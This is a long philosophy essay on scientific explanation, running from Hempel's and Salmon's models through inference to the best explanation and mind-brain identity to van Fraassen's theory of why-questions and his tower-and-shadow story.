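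Hempel had said that laws make particular facts relevant to the event. Jones's birth control pills refute this, since an exceptionless law connects taking them with not being pregnant, yet they are irrelevant to why he isn't pregnant. One could reply that Hempel's conditions were only meant to be necessary, so that a further condition could exclude the pills. Salmon answered that the 1948 paper had offered a full definition, which his own deductive examples satisfied. He also thought that the problem was more basic than a missing condition, because irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An argument that mentions the pills still gives a good reason to believe that Jones isn't pregnant, but it doesn't explain why he isn't.

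### Paresis

Paresis is a brain disease that some people with untreated syphilis develop. Only people who have had syphilis get it, and only a small proportion of them do. Michael Scriven argued that a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis, even though, if she had known only about the syphilis, she should have predicted that he would not develop paresis. If Scriven is right, some adequate explanations could not have served as predictions, and r does not have to be close to 1.

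Hempel denied that syphilis explains paresis by itself, just as buying a ticket does not explain winning the Irish sweepstakes, although the winner must have bought one. He gave a fuller answer for skin cancer, some cases of which are caused by strong ultraviolet radiation, although most people exposed to it stay healthy. Hempel thought that someone who explains a patient's cancer by the radiation relies on the unstated premise that this patient was sensitive to it. The cancer follows once that premise is added, and anyone who had known about the sensitivity could have predicted it.

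The sweepstakes comparison is less damaging than it looks. The ticket and the infection are each necessary for an outcome that remains unlikely. If the infection still seems to explain more, that is probably because it damages the brain, while the ticket has no effect on the draw. The appeal to a hidden sensitivity is stronger, but it only works where a hidden factor exists. Radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, so the chance that a particular atom decays in a particular minute is about 1 in 8,000. According to physics, that chance does not depend on the atom's age or on anything outside it. If the atom does decay in that minute, no further premise could have made the decay probable.

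Hempel can explain what happens to large numbers of atoms, since a 10-milligram sample will almost certainly have shrunk to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams after 7.64 days. But his high-probability requirement gives odd results even for coins. Suppose someone flips a fair coin ten times and gets one of the 1,024 possible sequences. Each of the other 1,023 had a probability of 1,023/1,024 of not coming up, so Hempel can explain why each did not. Ruling out all 1,023 leaves only the sequence that did come up, but he cannot explain that one, because its probability was 1/1,024. He knew that statistical explanations of separate events may not combine into an explanation of all of them together, and he treated this as a difference between statistical and deductive explanations.

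### Relevance in place of high probability

Salmon replaced the high-probability requirement with statistical relevance. Within a class A, a factor C is relevant to E if P(E given A and C) differs from P(E given A). The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| Class A | Factor C | Event E | P(E given A) | P(E given A and C) | Is E probable given A and C? | Is C relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
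| People with colds | Vitamin C | Recovery within a week | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Adults | Untreated syphilis | Paresis | 0.001 | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Streptococcus patients | Resistant strain, no treatment | Quick recovery | 0.5 | 0.1 | No | Yes |

Relevance gives the right result for vitamin C and for syphilis. It also rules out the pills as an explanation of why a man does not become pregnant, because the probability that he becomes pregnant is zero with or without them.

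On Salmon's model, an explanation is not an argument. The explainer states how probable E is in the whole class, divides the class into groups with different probabilities, and says which group the case belongs to. No further factor may change the probability within a group. In the last row of the table, a patient recovers quickly although his circumstances made this less likely. Salmon accepted that the information explains his recovery and that the same information would have explained his failure to recover, which many people find hard to believe. He reasoned that if the outcome is really a matter of chance, nothing further distinguishes a patient who recovers from one who doesn't, so there is nothing more to understand about either. Coffa put this model on the ontic side because its probabilities are facts about frequencies in the world, not measures of how strongly anyone should believe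 something.

Statistical relevance does not solve the problem of the flagpole. If the length of a shadow changes the probability that the pole has a certain height, then the height also changes the probability that the shadow has a certain length, so relevance holds in both directions, as reasons to believe do. Statistical relevance only partly solves the problem of the barometer. Given the air pressure, the barometer reading makes no difference to the probability of a storm, but the same would be true if a falling barometer lowered the air pressure and the low pressure then caused the storm.

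The peanut allergy case from the last section is also a problem for Salmon's model. The boy ate peanuts, but a wasp sting gave him hives before the peanuts could have any effect. If peanuts and stings each make hives certain in such a boy, the model puts all the boys who have had either of them in a single group, because they have the same probability of hives. The father can know that his son is in this group without knowing which of the two produced the hives. Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms and turned to causal processes.

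### Reasons why and reasons to believe

In an example from *Resisting Explanation*, a bad smell in the house is a reason to believe that there is a skunk outside, while the skunk is the reason why the house smells. The essay attributes part of the confusion between these two kinds of reason to the word "argument". In the formal sense, an argument is a set of premises from which a conclusion follows. In the everyday sense, it gives someone grounds for believing the conclusion. The two senses differ because every statement follows from itself, but no statement is a reason to believe itself. Hempel's schema treats an explanation as an argument only in the formal sense, but his claim that an explanation gives reason to expect the event requires the everyday sense.

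An explanation can give the reason why an event occurred even when the event itself is our reason to believe the explanation. Dark lines appear in the spectrum of a star because hydrogen and other elements in its atmosphere absorb light of certain wavelengths, but the lines may be the only evidence that the atmosphere contains those elements. Hempel called explanations like this "self-evidencing", because the event they explain is an indispensable part of the evidence for the explanans.

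He argued that they are not circular. An astronomer who used the hydrogen to convince a doubter that the lines exist would be reasoning in a circle. But anyone who asks why there are lines already accepts that they exist, and the statement that they occur is evidence for one of the explanation's premises, not a premise itself.

Scriven used a similar case against the prediction thesis. A bridge collapses, and investigators find signs of metal fatigue and rule out excessive load and outside damage. Only the collapse shows that the fatigue was severe enough to bring the bridge down, so nobody could have used this explanation to predict it. Hempel replied that his thesis was conditional, and that someone who had known beforehand how severe the fatigue was could have predicted the collapse. That is correct, but it also shows how little the explanation's value depends on giving reasons to believe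 that the bridge fell. The investigators already believe this from seeing the wreck, and they want the explanation even though it gives them no additional ground for the belief.

*Resisting Explanation* proposes that explaining and arguing are two processes that supply each other with material. Explaining starts from a surprising fact and produces possible causes, and arguing collects evidence to decide which of them to accept. An accepted cause may then need explaining itself. For example, a driver whose car won't start thinks that the battery may be dead, tests it, and finds that it is. But the battery is almost new, so she is surprised that it died, looks for a further cause, and suspects that the alternator has been overcharging it.

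This account fits the astronomers and the bridge investigators better than Hempel's does, because it allows an event to be evidence for its cause. It is less complete as a theory of explanation, because it treats explaining as producing hypotheses about causes, in a broad sense of "cause", without specifying what makes something a cause in that sense. The essay calls its own talk of satisfying "explanatory requirements" intolerably vague, and suggests only that they will include being able to predict and control one's surroundings.

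### What survives of expectability

Early in his 1965 essay, Hempel wrote that an explanation shows that the event "was to be expected". At the end, he wrote that it shows how the event fits into a "nomic nexus", a network of laws. Salmon noticed that these are different ideas and connected them with a point from Peter Railton's 1980 dissertation. An event can fall under a law even if nobody should have expected it, as when a particular radon atom decays in a particular minute. Hempel required expectability, so he could not count the decay as explained. Railton thought it better to keep the requirement of a law and drop the requirement of expectability.

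Part of Hempel's idea still holds. If the laws leave nothing to chance, a complete statement of the laws and conditions entails the event, so anyone who had it in time could have predicted the event. If chance plays a part, a person can still gain the right degree of expectation, even if it is low. On the illustrative figures, a doctor who learns that her patient has untreated syphilis should raise her estimate of his risk of paresis from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. She still expects him to escape it, but if he develops it, she is much better placed to understand why than a colleague who doesn't know about the infection. An explanation must give more than the right expectation, though, because the surveyor who has measured the shadow also has the right expectation about the height of the pole, and the shadow doesn't explain the height.

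Some philosophers therefore keep Hempel's idea and add to it. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher did this with their theories of unification, and Richard Double has defended a probability requirement for explanations of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another option, which is to change what statistical theories are taken to explain. Quantum mechanics might explain only why radon atoms have a certain probability of decaying. That probability follows deductively from the theory, so no separate statistical form of explanation is needed. But then nothing explains why a particular atom decayed when it did, and if Jones's recovery was also a matter of chance, nothing explains why he recovered.

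## Explanation as a reason to believe a hypothesis: McLaughlin and Kim on mind and brain

Hempel thought that an explanation gives people reason to believe that an event happened. They also reason in the opposite direction, from an event they already believe in to a hypothesis that would explain it. Suppose the earthquake knocked down one block of flats and left its neighbors standing. The engineer concludes that the builders used poor mortar, because nothing else she can think of would explain the difference as well. The astronomers who infer from dark lines in a star's spectrum that its atmosphere contains hydrogen reason in the same way. In 1965 the American philosopher Gilbert Harman gave this pattern its usual name, inference to the best explanation:

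- F is a fact.
- If hypothesis H were true, it would explain F.
- No rival hypothesis would explain F as well.
- Therefore, H is probably true.

Lipton added that people can choose only among the explanations available to them, and that the best of these must also be "sufficiently good" (quoted in Eronen's *Hypothetical Identities*, 2014).

### Why should the best explanation be true?

"Best" can mean two things here, which Lipton called the likeliest explanation and the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to put people to sleep" is very likely true but explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory can connect a hundred odd facts and still be almost certainly false. If "best" means likeliest, the rule is just to believe whatever is most probable, and explanation plays no part in it. If it means loveliest,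 the rule is informative but needs a defense, because nothing guarantees that the world is easy for human beings to understand. Van Fraassen added that the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be the best of a bad lot. If the townsman has heard only of curses and bad luck, choosing the better of the two will not lead him to the mortar.

One reply is that investigators rarely start from a random lot of hypotheses. The engineer considers mortar and foundations rather than curses because of what she already knows about buildings, and she can later have the mortar tested in a laboratory. This is a good defense of inferences in familiar fields, but it helps less where nobody has much background knowledge or any way of checking the answer.

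A more ambitious reply appeals to the success of science. According to the "no-miracles argument", it would be a miracle if scientific theories worked so well without being at least roughly true, so the methods that produced them, including inference to the best explanation, must be fairly reliable. But this argument is itself an inference to the best explanation, so it seems to assume its own conclusion. Defenders often answer with reliabilism, the view that a method can justify beliefs because it tends to produce true ones, even if its users cannot show that it does. Newman (2010), in *The No-Miracles Argument, reliabilism, and a methodological version of the generality problem*, thinks this answer fails because any piece of reasoning is an instance of many methods. The engineer's inference is an inference to the best explanation, an inference about brick buildings, and an inference by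 someone who hasn't slept. These methods may differ in reliability, and reliabilists need a way to say which one counts.

Without a general guarantee that the better explanation is also the more probable one, a defender has to show why it is in each case. Philosophers have argued about this in most detail for the relation between conscious experience and the brain.

### Accounting for a correlation

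Brian McLaughlin, an American philosopher of mind, starts from what he calls the Correlation Thesis. According to this thesis, every type of bodily sensation, such as pain or itching, has a corresponding type of physical or functional state, and by a law of nature a being has the sensation if and only if it is in that state. (A functional state is defined by its causes and effects.) Philosophers usually use "C-fiber stimulation", named after a kind of nerve fiber that carries pain signals, as a placeholder for whatever physical state neuroscientists eventually find goes with pain. In *In Defense of New Wave Materialism* (2001), McLaughlin points out that the thesis would not solve the mind-body problem, because materialists can accept it, and so can dualists, who hold that the mental is something over and above the physical, and panpsychists, who hold that mentality is present throughout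 nature.

Lipton (1998), in *Binding the Mind*, lists four ways to account for a correlation. The correlation may be a coincidence. The two things may have a common cause, as a lightning flash and thunder both come from an electrical discharge. One may cause the other, as the discharge causes the thunder. Or the two may be identical, as water is present wherever H₂O is because water is H₂O.

McLaughlin thinks that identity best explains the Correlation Thesis. According to his Type Identity Thesis, each type of sensation *is* a type of physical or functional state. He borrows Saul Kripke's principle that if A and B are identical, they could not have been distinct. So if pain is C-fiber stimulation, nobody could have one without the other, and the correlation follows. McLaughlin and Christopher Hill had defended the identity of sensations and brain states in 1999, against the dualist David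 Chalmers. The main rival to identity is a brute law, a basic law of nature that connects a brain state with a feeling and has no further explanation. Herbert Feigl called such laws "nomological danglers" because they would hang loose from the rest of science.

Evidence can eliminate some of the alternatives to identity, as Hohwy (2011) shows in *Mind-brain identity and evidential insulation*, first for water and H₂O and then for the brain. If a feeling and a brain state always occur at the same time, the brain state probably doesn't produce the feeling as a discharge produces thunder. If changing the brain state always changes the feeling, they probably don't have a common cause either, since tampering with one effect of a common cause leaves the other as it was. Changing a barometer's reading by hand, for example, doesn't change the weather. A brute law, however, could also make the feeling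 occur at exactly the same time as the brain state and change whenever the brain state changes. Hohwy objects that such a law would fit badly with the rest of science. He also argues against dualists who think that feelings have no effects, which conflicts with the evidence that they do, and against those who think that a non-physical mind acts on the body, which conflicts with the evidence that physical events have purely physical causes. The second group also faces a problem that Kim had raised, of saying what would connect a particular mind with a particular body.

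### What Bayes' rule leaves for explanation to do

Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, makes the difficulty precise. Let I be the hypothesis that pain is identical with a certain brain state, L the hypothesis that a brute law connects the two, and C the strict correlation between them. Write P(C | I) for the probability of C if I is true. The rule implies:

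P(I | C) / P(L | C) = [P(C | I) / P(C | L)] × [P(I) / P(L)]

The left side is how probable identity is relative to the brute law once the correlation is known. Pain and the brain state must occur together if they are identical, and also if a strict law connects them, so P(C | I) and P(C | L) are both 1. The first fraction on the right is therefore 1, and the correlation does not change the ratio.

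In the following table, the evidence is a long series of tests in which the feeling and the brain state always occurred together. The starting probabilities are invented.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the tests | Probability of the results if the hypothesis is true | Probability after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.30 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Brute law | 0.10 | 1 | 0.22 |
| No strict correlation | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

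The tests more than double the probability of identity, but they raise the probability of the brute law by the same factor, so identity remains three times as probable as the law. A dualist who began with the two probabilities reversed would end up with the law three times as probable as identity, without mishandling the evidence.

A physicalist, someone who thinks that everything is physical, might object that identity requires a strict correlation, whereas dualists needn't believe in strict laws at all. Finding the correlation does therefore favor identity over dualism in general. But it doesn't favor identity over the serious rival, a dualism that already accepts a strict law.

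If identity explains the correlation better, the advantage has to lie in P(I) and P(L), the probabilities that the hypotheses deserve apart from the correlation. McLaughlin seems to accept this. Eronen quotes him as preferring identity on "holistic grounds of overall coherence and simplicity with respect to total theory". An identity theorist needs one kind of state where the dualist needs two kinds and a law to connect them. Van Fraassen argued against giving the better explanation extra probability after applying Bayes' rule, because anyone known to follow such a policy can be led into a series of bets on which she is certain to lose money.

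### Kim's objections

Kim is the argument's best-known critic, though he set out a version of it himself in a 1966 paper. He wrote there that a correlation "cries out for an explanation", while it makes no sense to ask why Cicero is Tully, since both names refer to the same man. By 2005, in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, he had come to think that identities don't explain correlations.

Kim argues in part that a correlation requires two distinct things. Suppose Ruth keeps separate notes on the morning star and the evening star and notices that their sizes always match. When she learns that both are Venus, she no longer has two planets whose matching sizes need explaining. Similarly, if pain is C-fiber stimulation, there was never a correlation for the identity to explain.

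Hohwy replies that the thing to be explained is the *evidence* for a correlation. Ruth had two matching sets of notes, and she can reasonably ask why they matched. "Because there is only one planet" is a good answer, and it competes with others, such as that she copied one set from the other. This seems right, and it meets the objection that the inference has nothing to explain. Hohwy's point doesn't change the calculation in the table, which already used the test results as evidence.

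Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig (2013), in *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication*, turn Kim's objection into a dilemma. Identity theorists usually say that identities need no explanation because it is trivial that a thing is itself. But it is equally trivial that a thing occurs whenever it occurs, so the correlation needs no explanation either, and the argument for identity has nothing left to explain. If the correlation does need explaining, so does the identity, and since nobody can explain it, the identity theorist has a brute fact just as the dualist has a brute law. Simplicity can still favor identity in the second case, because it posits one kind of state instead of two. But identity theorists can no longer argue that only the dualist leaves something unexplained.

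Kim also claimed that scientists explain correlations by looking for a common cause or a single underlying process, not by identifying the correlated things with each other. McLaughlin replied with the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who calculated in the 1860s that electromagnetic waves travel at about the speed of light and proposed that light consists of such waves. According to McLaughlin, this identity explains why light and electromagnetic waves are found in the same places.

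Eronen agrees that Maxwell's identity explained something, but thinks McLaughlin is wrong about what. Maxwell wanted to explain why light and electromagnetic waves have the same speed, and experiments could show that his hypothesis was wrong. If light is electromagnetic, then electromagnetic waves must also reflect, refract and interfere with one another, and Heinrich Hertz found in the 1880s that they do. Eronen sees the same pattern in research on the eye. In 1969 Horace Barlow and William Levick reported very rare cells in the cat's retina that responded sluggishly to light, and more strongly the brighter it was. Biologists later found rare cells containing the pigment melanopsin that respond in much the same way, and proposed that they are the same type of cell. This identity also explains a resemblance and suggests further tests, whereas the identity of pain with a brain state, as McLaughlin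 defends it, does neither.

Eronen adds that properties which always go together are often distinct. Every particle with half-integer spin (a quantum property) is a fermion, one of the two basic classes of particle, and every fermion has half-integer spin, but having that spin and being a fermion are different properties. So correlation isn't enough for identity, which McLaughlin can accept. Physicists can derive this connection from deeper theory, which gives them a better explanation than identity, but nobody has a comparable derivation for pain.

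In *Explanatory Pluralism and the Heuristic Identity Theory* (2001), Robert McCauley and William Bechtel defend identities without McLaughlin's starting point. They treat an identity between a mental process and a brain process as a hypothesis that scientists adopt early on because it suggests new experiments. They accept it because of the research that follows, and they reject the idea that neuroscience first collects correlations and then looks for something to explain them. Their approach fits the cells in the retina well, but Eronen doubts that anyone has said which further experiments the identity suggests for the felt quality of pain.

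### Identities as premises

The philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker defended identities without asking them to explain correlations. They argued that people should accept an identity because it allows them to explain other things. Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, sets out their main example, which runs roughly:

- Lowering the average kinetic energy of H₂O molecules makes them form a lattice.
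- Water is H₂O, temperature is average molecular kinetic energy, and freezing is the forming of a lattice.
- Therefore, lowering the temperature of water makes it freeze.

Without the second line, a chemist could explain everything the molecules do and still have no explanation of why the pond froze.

Kim replied that physics does all the explaining in the first line, and that identities "serve only as rewrite rules", which put a finished explanation into a different vocabulary. The second line adds no new cause or process. This follows naturally from Kim's extensional way of counting explanations. In the terms of this debate, Block's answer is that explanation is intensional. A person can know that the molecules formed a lattice without knowing that the water froze, so she can also have an explanation of the one without an explanation of the other. Which of them is right depends on whether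 explanations only have to report relations in the world or also have to answer the question someone has. Since Kim himself held that explaining improves what people know, it is hard to see how he could dismiss a line that someone needs in order to understand a frozen pond.

Even if Kim were right about rewriting, identities might still have evidence in their favor. Andrew Melnyk, reviewing *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, points out that a claim can improve an explanation without adding a cause to it. "Water is H₂O" makes the account of the pond simpler because it leaves one substance there instead of two. Melnyk also suggests that identity theorists could give up inference to the best explanation and use Kitcher's theory of evidence, on which a hypothesis does well if it fits the data while leaving few entities and laws as basic. Identity does better than the brute law on this test,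 whether or not identities explain anything. Both replies appeal to simplicity, which was already the main consideration left after the calculation with Bayes' rule.

Block and Stalnaker's strategy can do more for pain if one starts instead from how pain affects behavior. Suppose that C-fiber stimulation makes people pull their hands away from a hot stove. If pain is C-fiber stimulation, it follows that pain makes them pull their hands away. If pain is a separate state that a brute law links to the stimulation, it follows only that pain is present when the hand moves. The stimulation is enough to move the hand, so pain seems to play no causal role. If people already know that pain moves hands, then this fact can support identity over the brute law, because it is much more probable given identity. A dualist can avoid this result by denying that pain causes anything, but few people find that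 easy to believe.

Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig accept this argument for identity but think that McLaughlin can't use it. If pain is the state that injuries cause and that makes people pull away, neuroscientists only have to find the state that does this to deduce the identity. This is the view of David Lewis and David Armstrong, who thought that the concept of pain contains a description of its causes and effects. McLaughlin rejects their view, but he could answer that people learn from experience what pain does, and that this doesn't have to be part of the concept.

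Morris notices that all explanations that use identities as premises can be reversed, which is awkward. If the presence of H₂O and "water is H₂O" explain why there is water in the glass, then the presence of water and the same identity explain why there is H₂O in it. Explanations normally run one way, as when a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the other way round. An identity has no direction, so an explanation that uses one has to get its direction from something else, which in the case of the pond is the molecular theory in the first line.

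### The explanatory gap

Suppose neuroscientists have found the brain state that always goes with pain, and everyone accepts that pain is that state. It can still seem mysterious why being in that state hurts. Joseph Levine called this an "explanatory gap" in 1983. The identity of water with H₂O doesn't seem mysterious in the same way. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson argue in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* that someone who knew all the physical facts and had the concept of water could work out that water is H₂O. She would know from the physical facts that H₂O is the clear liquid that fills the lakes, and from her concept that water is whatever fits that description. No similar reasoning seems to lead from facts about nerve cells to what a toothache feels like.

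Identity theorists have often replied that it is a mistake to ask why C-fiber stimulation gives rise to pain, because the question assumes that they are two things, and nobody can explain why a thing is itself. Morris objects that if "water is H₂O" only expresses the trivial fact that water is itself, it can't help to explain why ponds freeze. If it is informative enough to be a useful premise, then other identities can explain it. For example, if Mark Twain is Samuel Langhorne, and Samuel Langhorne is Sam Clemens, that explains why Twain is Clemens. Morris concedes that this isn't a deep explanation, and he doesn't think that identity theorists have much to fear from it. But it does mean that they can't close the explanatory gap just by declaring the question meaningless.

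According to Closer To Truth's *McLaughlin's Neurobiologicalism*, McLaughlin accepts that nobody will be able to derive how pain feels from a description of the brain, however much neuroscience advances. But he thinks the gap is in what people can derive and grasp, not between two things in the world. Similarly, Ruth can't work out from her concept of the morning star that it is the evening star, even though they are the same planet. But she can close her gap by learning some astronomy, so McLaughlin has to explain why the gap about pain stays open.

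He appeals to the special character of *phenomenal concepts*, the concepts people use when they think of an experience in terms of how it feels. A person applies the concept of pain by attending to her own pain and recognizing it, without needing a theory about its causes. She applies the concept of C-fiber stimulation, even to herself, through theory and instruments. David Papineau, who holds a similar view, says that phenomenal concepts don't invoke causal roles, so they contain no description for the physical facts to fit. Two concepts that work so differently can pick out the same state even if nobody can get from one to the other by reasoning alone.

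Hill and McLaughlin used this to answer one of Kripke's arguments. If pain is C-fiber stimulation, neither can exist without the other, but it seems easy to imagine a being with the stimulation and no pain. Heat also seems as if it could exist without molecular motion, but there people are really imagining the *sensation* of heat without the motion. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because the sensation is the pain. Lipton argues that scientists could identify heat with molecular motion because they first set aside the feeling of heat, but anyone who sets aside the feeling of pain has lost the thing she wanted to identify.

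Hill and McLaughlin reply that pain and the brain state seem separable because people imagine them in different ways. To imagine a pain, a person calls up something like the feeling itself, and to imagine a brain state she pictures cells or uses a theory. She can do either without the other, and she could do so just as easily if pain were the brain state. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the appearance of separability is to be expected whether or not the two are identical, so it is no evidence for either hypothesis.

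In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers answers with a dilemma about whatever feature of our concepts is supposed to account for the gap. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person that lacks the feature, then physics doesn't explain why we have it, and there is a new gap. If we can't, then even a "zombie", a physical duplicate that has no experiences, has the feature. But a zombie has no experiences to know about, so the feature can't account for what we know about ours. A materialist can accept the new gap and say that it, too, lies only in what people can derive. That is consistent, but it gives up the hope of explaining the gap entirely in physical terms, which was a large part of the strategy's appeal.

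Kim never accepted that pain is identical to a brain state. He thought that beliefs and desires can be reduced to their causal roles, but that the felt qualities of experience cannot. Still, in a note to *Consciousness and the Mind-Body Problem*, a chapter of his textbook on the philosophy of mind, he wrote that he had only given reasons for not being persuaded by the arguments for identity, and had not shown that the identity is false.

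## Explanation as the answer to a question

Block defended identities such as "water is H₂O" partly because people may need them to answer a question, such as why a pond froze. Other philosophers have built theories on the idea that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that nobody can judge the answer without knowing the question.

### A question with no acceptable answer

In the 1960s Sylvain Bromberger tried to define the state people are in when they need an explanation. Suppose the owner of the flat has not yet met the engineer and asks why the block collapsed. She considers a gas explosion, but the block had no gas; a demolition crew, but nobody had ordered one; and an earthquake, but the blocks on either side are still standing. She is sure that her question has a correct answer, but she has what seems to her a decisive objection to every answer she can think of. Bromberger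 called this a "p-predicament".

Someone who has forgotten whether a meeting is on Monday or Tuesday is not in a p-predicament, because he can think of two answers that may be right and only has to check. The owner has no answers left to check and needs a new idea, such as that poor mortar made her block weaker than its neighbors.

A p-predicament is also different from a feeling of puzzlement. Totherow (1999) points out in *Mental Causation and the Pragmatics of Explanation* that a drug could remove the feeling without answering the question. Following the logician Jaakko Hintikka, Totherow describes the asker as knowing that the block collapsed but not why. An explanation gives her the missing knowledge.

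Totherow quotes Bromberger's definition of another predicament, in which the question has a right answer that the person cannot conceive of. For example, a ship's doctor in 1700 who asked why his sailors had scurvy might have blamed the damp air and been content, but he could not have thought of the right answer, a lack of vitamin C, because nobody yet had the concept of a vitamin. According to Totherow, Kim had Bromberger's predicaments in mind when he called the need for an explanation an imperfect state of knowledge. But neither definition covers the townsman who blames a curse, since he sees no objection to his answer and could easily conceive of the right one.

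### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Bromberger gave why-questions the general form "Why is it the case that P?" and called P the presupposition. If P is false, the right response is to say so. But in unpublished work from 1974, Bengt Hansson pointed out that several questions can share the same P. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may ask why it was Adam who ate it, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the third question but not the second.

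Bas van Fraassen used this observation in his book *The Scientific Image*. Van Fraassen (1980), in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, one of its chapters, denied that a theory's power to explain is a special sign of its truth. In the next chapter he identified a why-question Q with three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

- P is the *topic*, the proposition that the asker wants explained.
- X is the *contrast class*, a set containing P and the alternatives to it.
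- R is the *relevance relation*, which settles what kind of thing counts as a reason.

The words of the question usually give only P, and listeners work out X and R from the situation. Van Fraassen adapts an example from Aristotle to show what R does. A father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This sounds impudent, because the father presumably wanted to hear something like "We're expecting company". But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears he has caused a short circuit, the son has given the right sort of answer.

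A direct answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A". Someone who gives it claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is relevant, meaning that it bears R to P and X. According to van Fraassen, "because" expresses only this last claim, that A is the kind of reason the asker wanted. Kim would say that a correct "because" expresses an objective relation, such as causation.

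It follows that a why-question has three presuppositions:

- The topic is true.
- No other member of the contrast class is true.
- At least one relevant proposition is true.

A question *arises* for a group of people if what they accept implies the first two and does not rule out the third. So a question can arise for one group and not for another. Followers of Aristotle asked Galileo's supporters why a body keeps its velocity when nothing pushes it, and the Galileans rejected the question. Physicists today likewise reject the question of why a uranium atom decayed at one moment rather than a moment later, because they don't think there is a reason.

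The contrast class also accounts for the mixed reactions to the explanation of paresis by syphilis. A mother who asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers don't can be told that only he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone at his country club had untreated syphilis too, there is no answer to why he, rather than another member, developed paresis.

### How good is an answer?

An answer can be true and relevant but still poor. Van Fraassen judged answers in three ways, though he warned that he was less confident in this part of his theory than in the rest.

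The first is how probable A is given K, his term for all the theories and information that the people in the conversation accept.

The second is how far A *favors* the topic over the alternatives. K as a whole can't be used to judge this, because it includes the fact that the block collapsed, and no answer can make a known fact more probable. The test therefore uses only a part of K, written K(Q), containing general theories and other facts that don't reveal the outcome. If K(Q) and A together imply the topic and rule out the alternatives, A rates highest. Otherwise, A does well if adding it to K(Q) shifts probability toward the topic and away from the alternatives.

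An answer can do this even if it makes the topic less probable. In van Fraassen's example there are a thousand alternatives. At first the topic and nine others have a probability of 0.099 each, and the remaining 990 share the last 0.01. Once A is added, the topic has a probability of 0.090 and each of the others about 0.0009. The topic is slightly less probable than before, but it is now about a hundred times as probable as any other alternative, when before it was tied with nine of them. This makes it easier to accept Salmon's view that a factor can explain an event that it made less likely.

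The third test compares the answer with other answers. Suppose a university has rejected Janet, and it admits a smaller proportion of women than of men. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but women more often apply to the departments that reject most applicants. Given only the overall rates, "because she is a woman" seems to favor rejection over admission. But Janet applied in history, and once that is known, her sex makes no further difference to the probability that she was rejected. Her choice of department *screens off* her sex, so it is the better answer.

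Van Fraassen offered no formula for combining the three tests. He also said that neither he nor anyone else could say much about how people select K(Q), which he left to the context.

### Two questions about one collapse

The earthquake example shows that the same facts can support different answers. Suppose the earthquake shook the whole street, but only the owner's block had poor mortar and only hers fell. The following chances are invented. In an earthquake, a block with poor mortar has a 1 in 2 chance of falling and a sound block a 1 in 100 chance. On a quiet night, a block with poor mortar has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

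The contrast class changes, but the topic, "This block fell on Tuesday night", stays the same, and so does R, which limits answers to events and conditions that led up to the fall. The table gives the odds of the topic against the one alternative in its contrast class after each answer.

| Alternative to the topic | "Because of the earthquake" | "Because of the mortar" |
|---|---|---|
| The block next door fell on Tuesday night | 1 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
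| This block fell on Monday night | 50,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If someone asks why this block fell and not the one next door, the answer is its poor mortar, because the earthquake shook both blocks. If she asks why it fell on Tuesday and not on Monday, the answer is the earthquake, because the mortar was just as poor on Monday.

The two figures of 1 to 1 are for a K(Q) that leaves out the other fact, and the larger figures are for a K(Q) that includes it. For example, the mortar makes a difference of 50 to 1 only if there was an earthquake. So a person who answers the first question takes the earthquake for granted, and a person who answers the second takes the mortar for granted.

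Van Fraassen noticed the same thing in an example from the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. Asked for the cause of a death on the road, a doctor might mention bleeding, a lawyer the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder the brakes, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the turning. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and points out that the driver could have avoided the accident if the shrubs had been lower, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and says the same about better brakes.

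Van Fraassen concludes that these answers are not fragments of a single complete explanation. An omniscient being would have all the information needed to answer any question about the death, but that information would be an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a person is a neighbor only in relation to someone else. A philosopher can accept everything he says about contrast classes and still reject this conclusion. David Lewis, for example, held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and on his view the doctor and the planner describe different parts of one history.

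### The tower and the shadow

Contrast classes do not solve the flagpole problem, because the length of the shadow favors the pole's actual height over every other height as strongly as possible. Van Fraassen attributed the asymmetry to the relevance relation R, because people who ask why a pole is as high as it is do not normally want the length of a shadow as an answer. If that is the whole reason, a change of interests should sometimes reverse the direction of explanation. He wrote a short story in which this seems to happen.

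A traveler is having tea on the terrace of a French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower reaches his chair. He complains, "Why must that tower have such a long shadow?" The Chevalier takes this as a serious question. He explains that he built the tower in 1930 on the spot where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. The tower's height, together with the sun's course and the laws of geometry, therefore explains the length of the shadow.

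That night a housemaid tells the traveler a different story. The tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved to the point of madness. He had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love at every sunset, and "that is why the tower had to be so high". Now the shadow seems to explain the height. (The housemaid then leaves through the wall, so she may be the murdered maid herself.)

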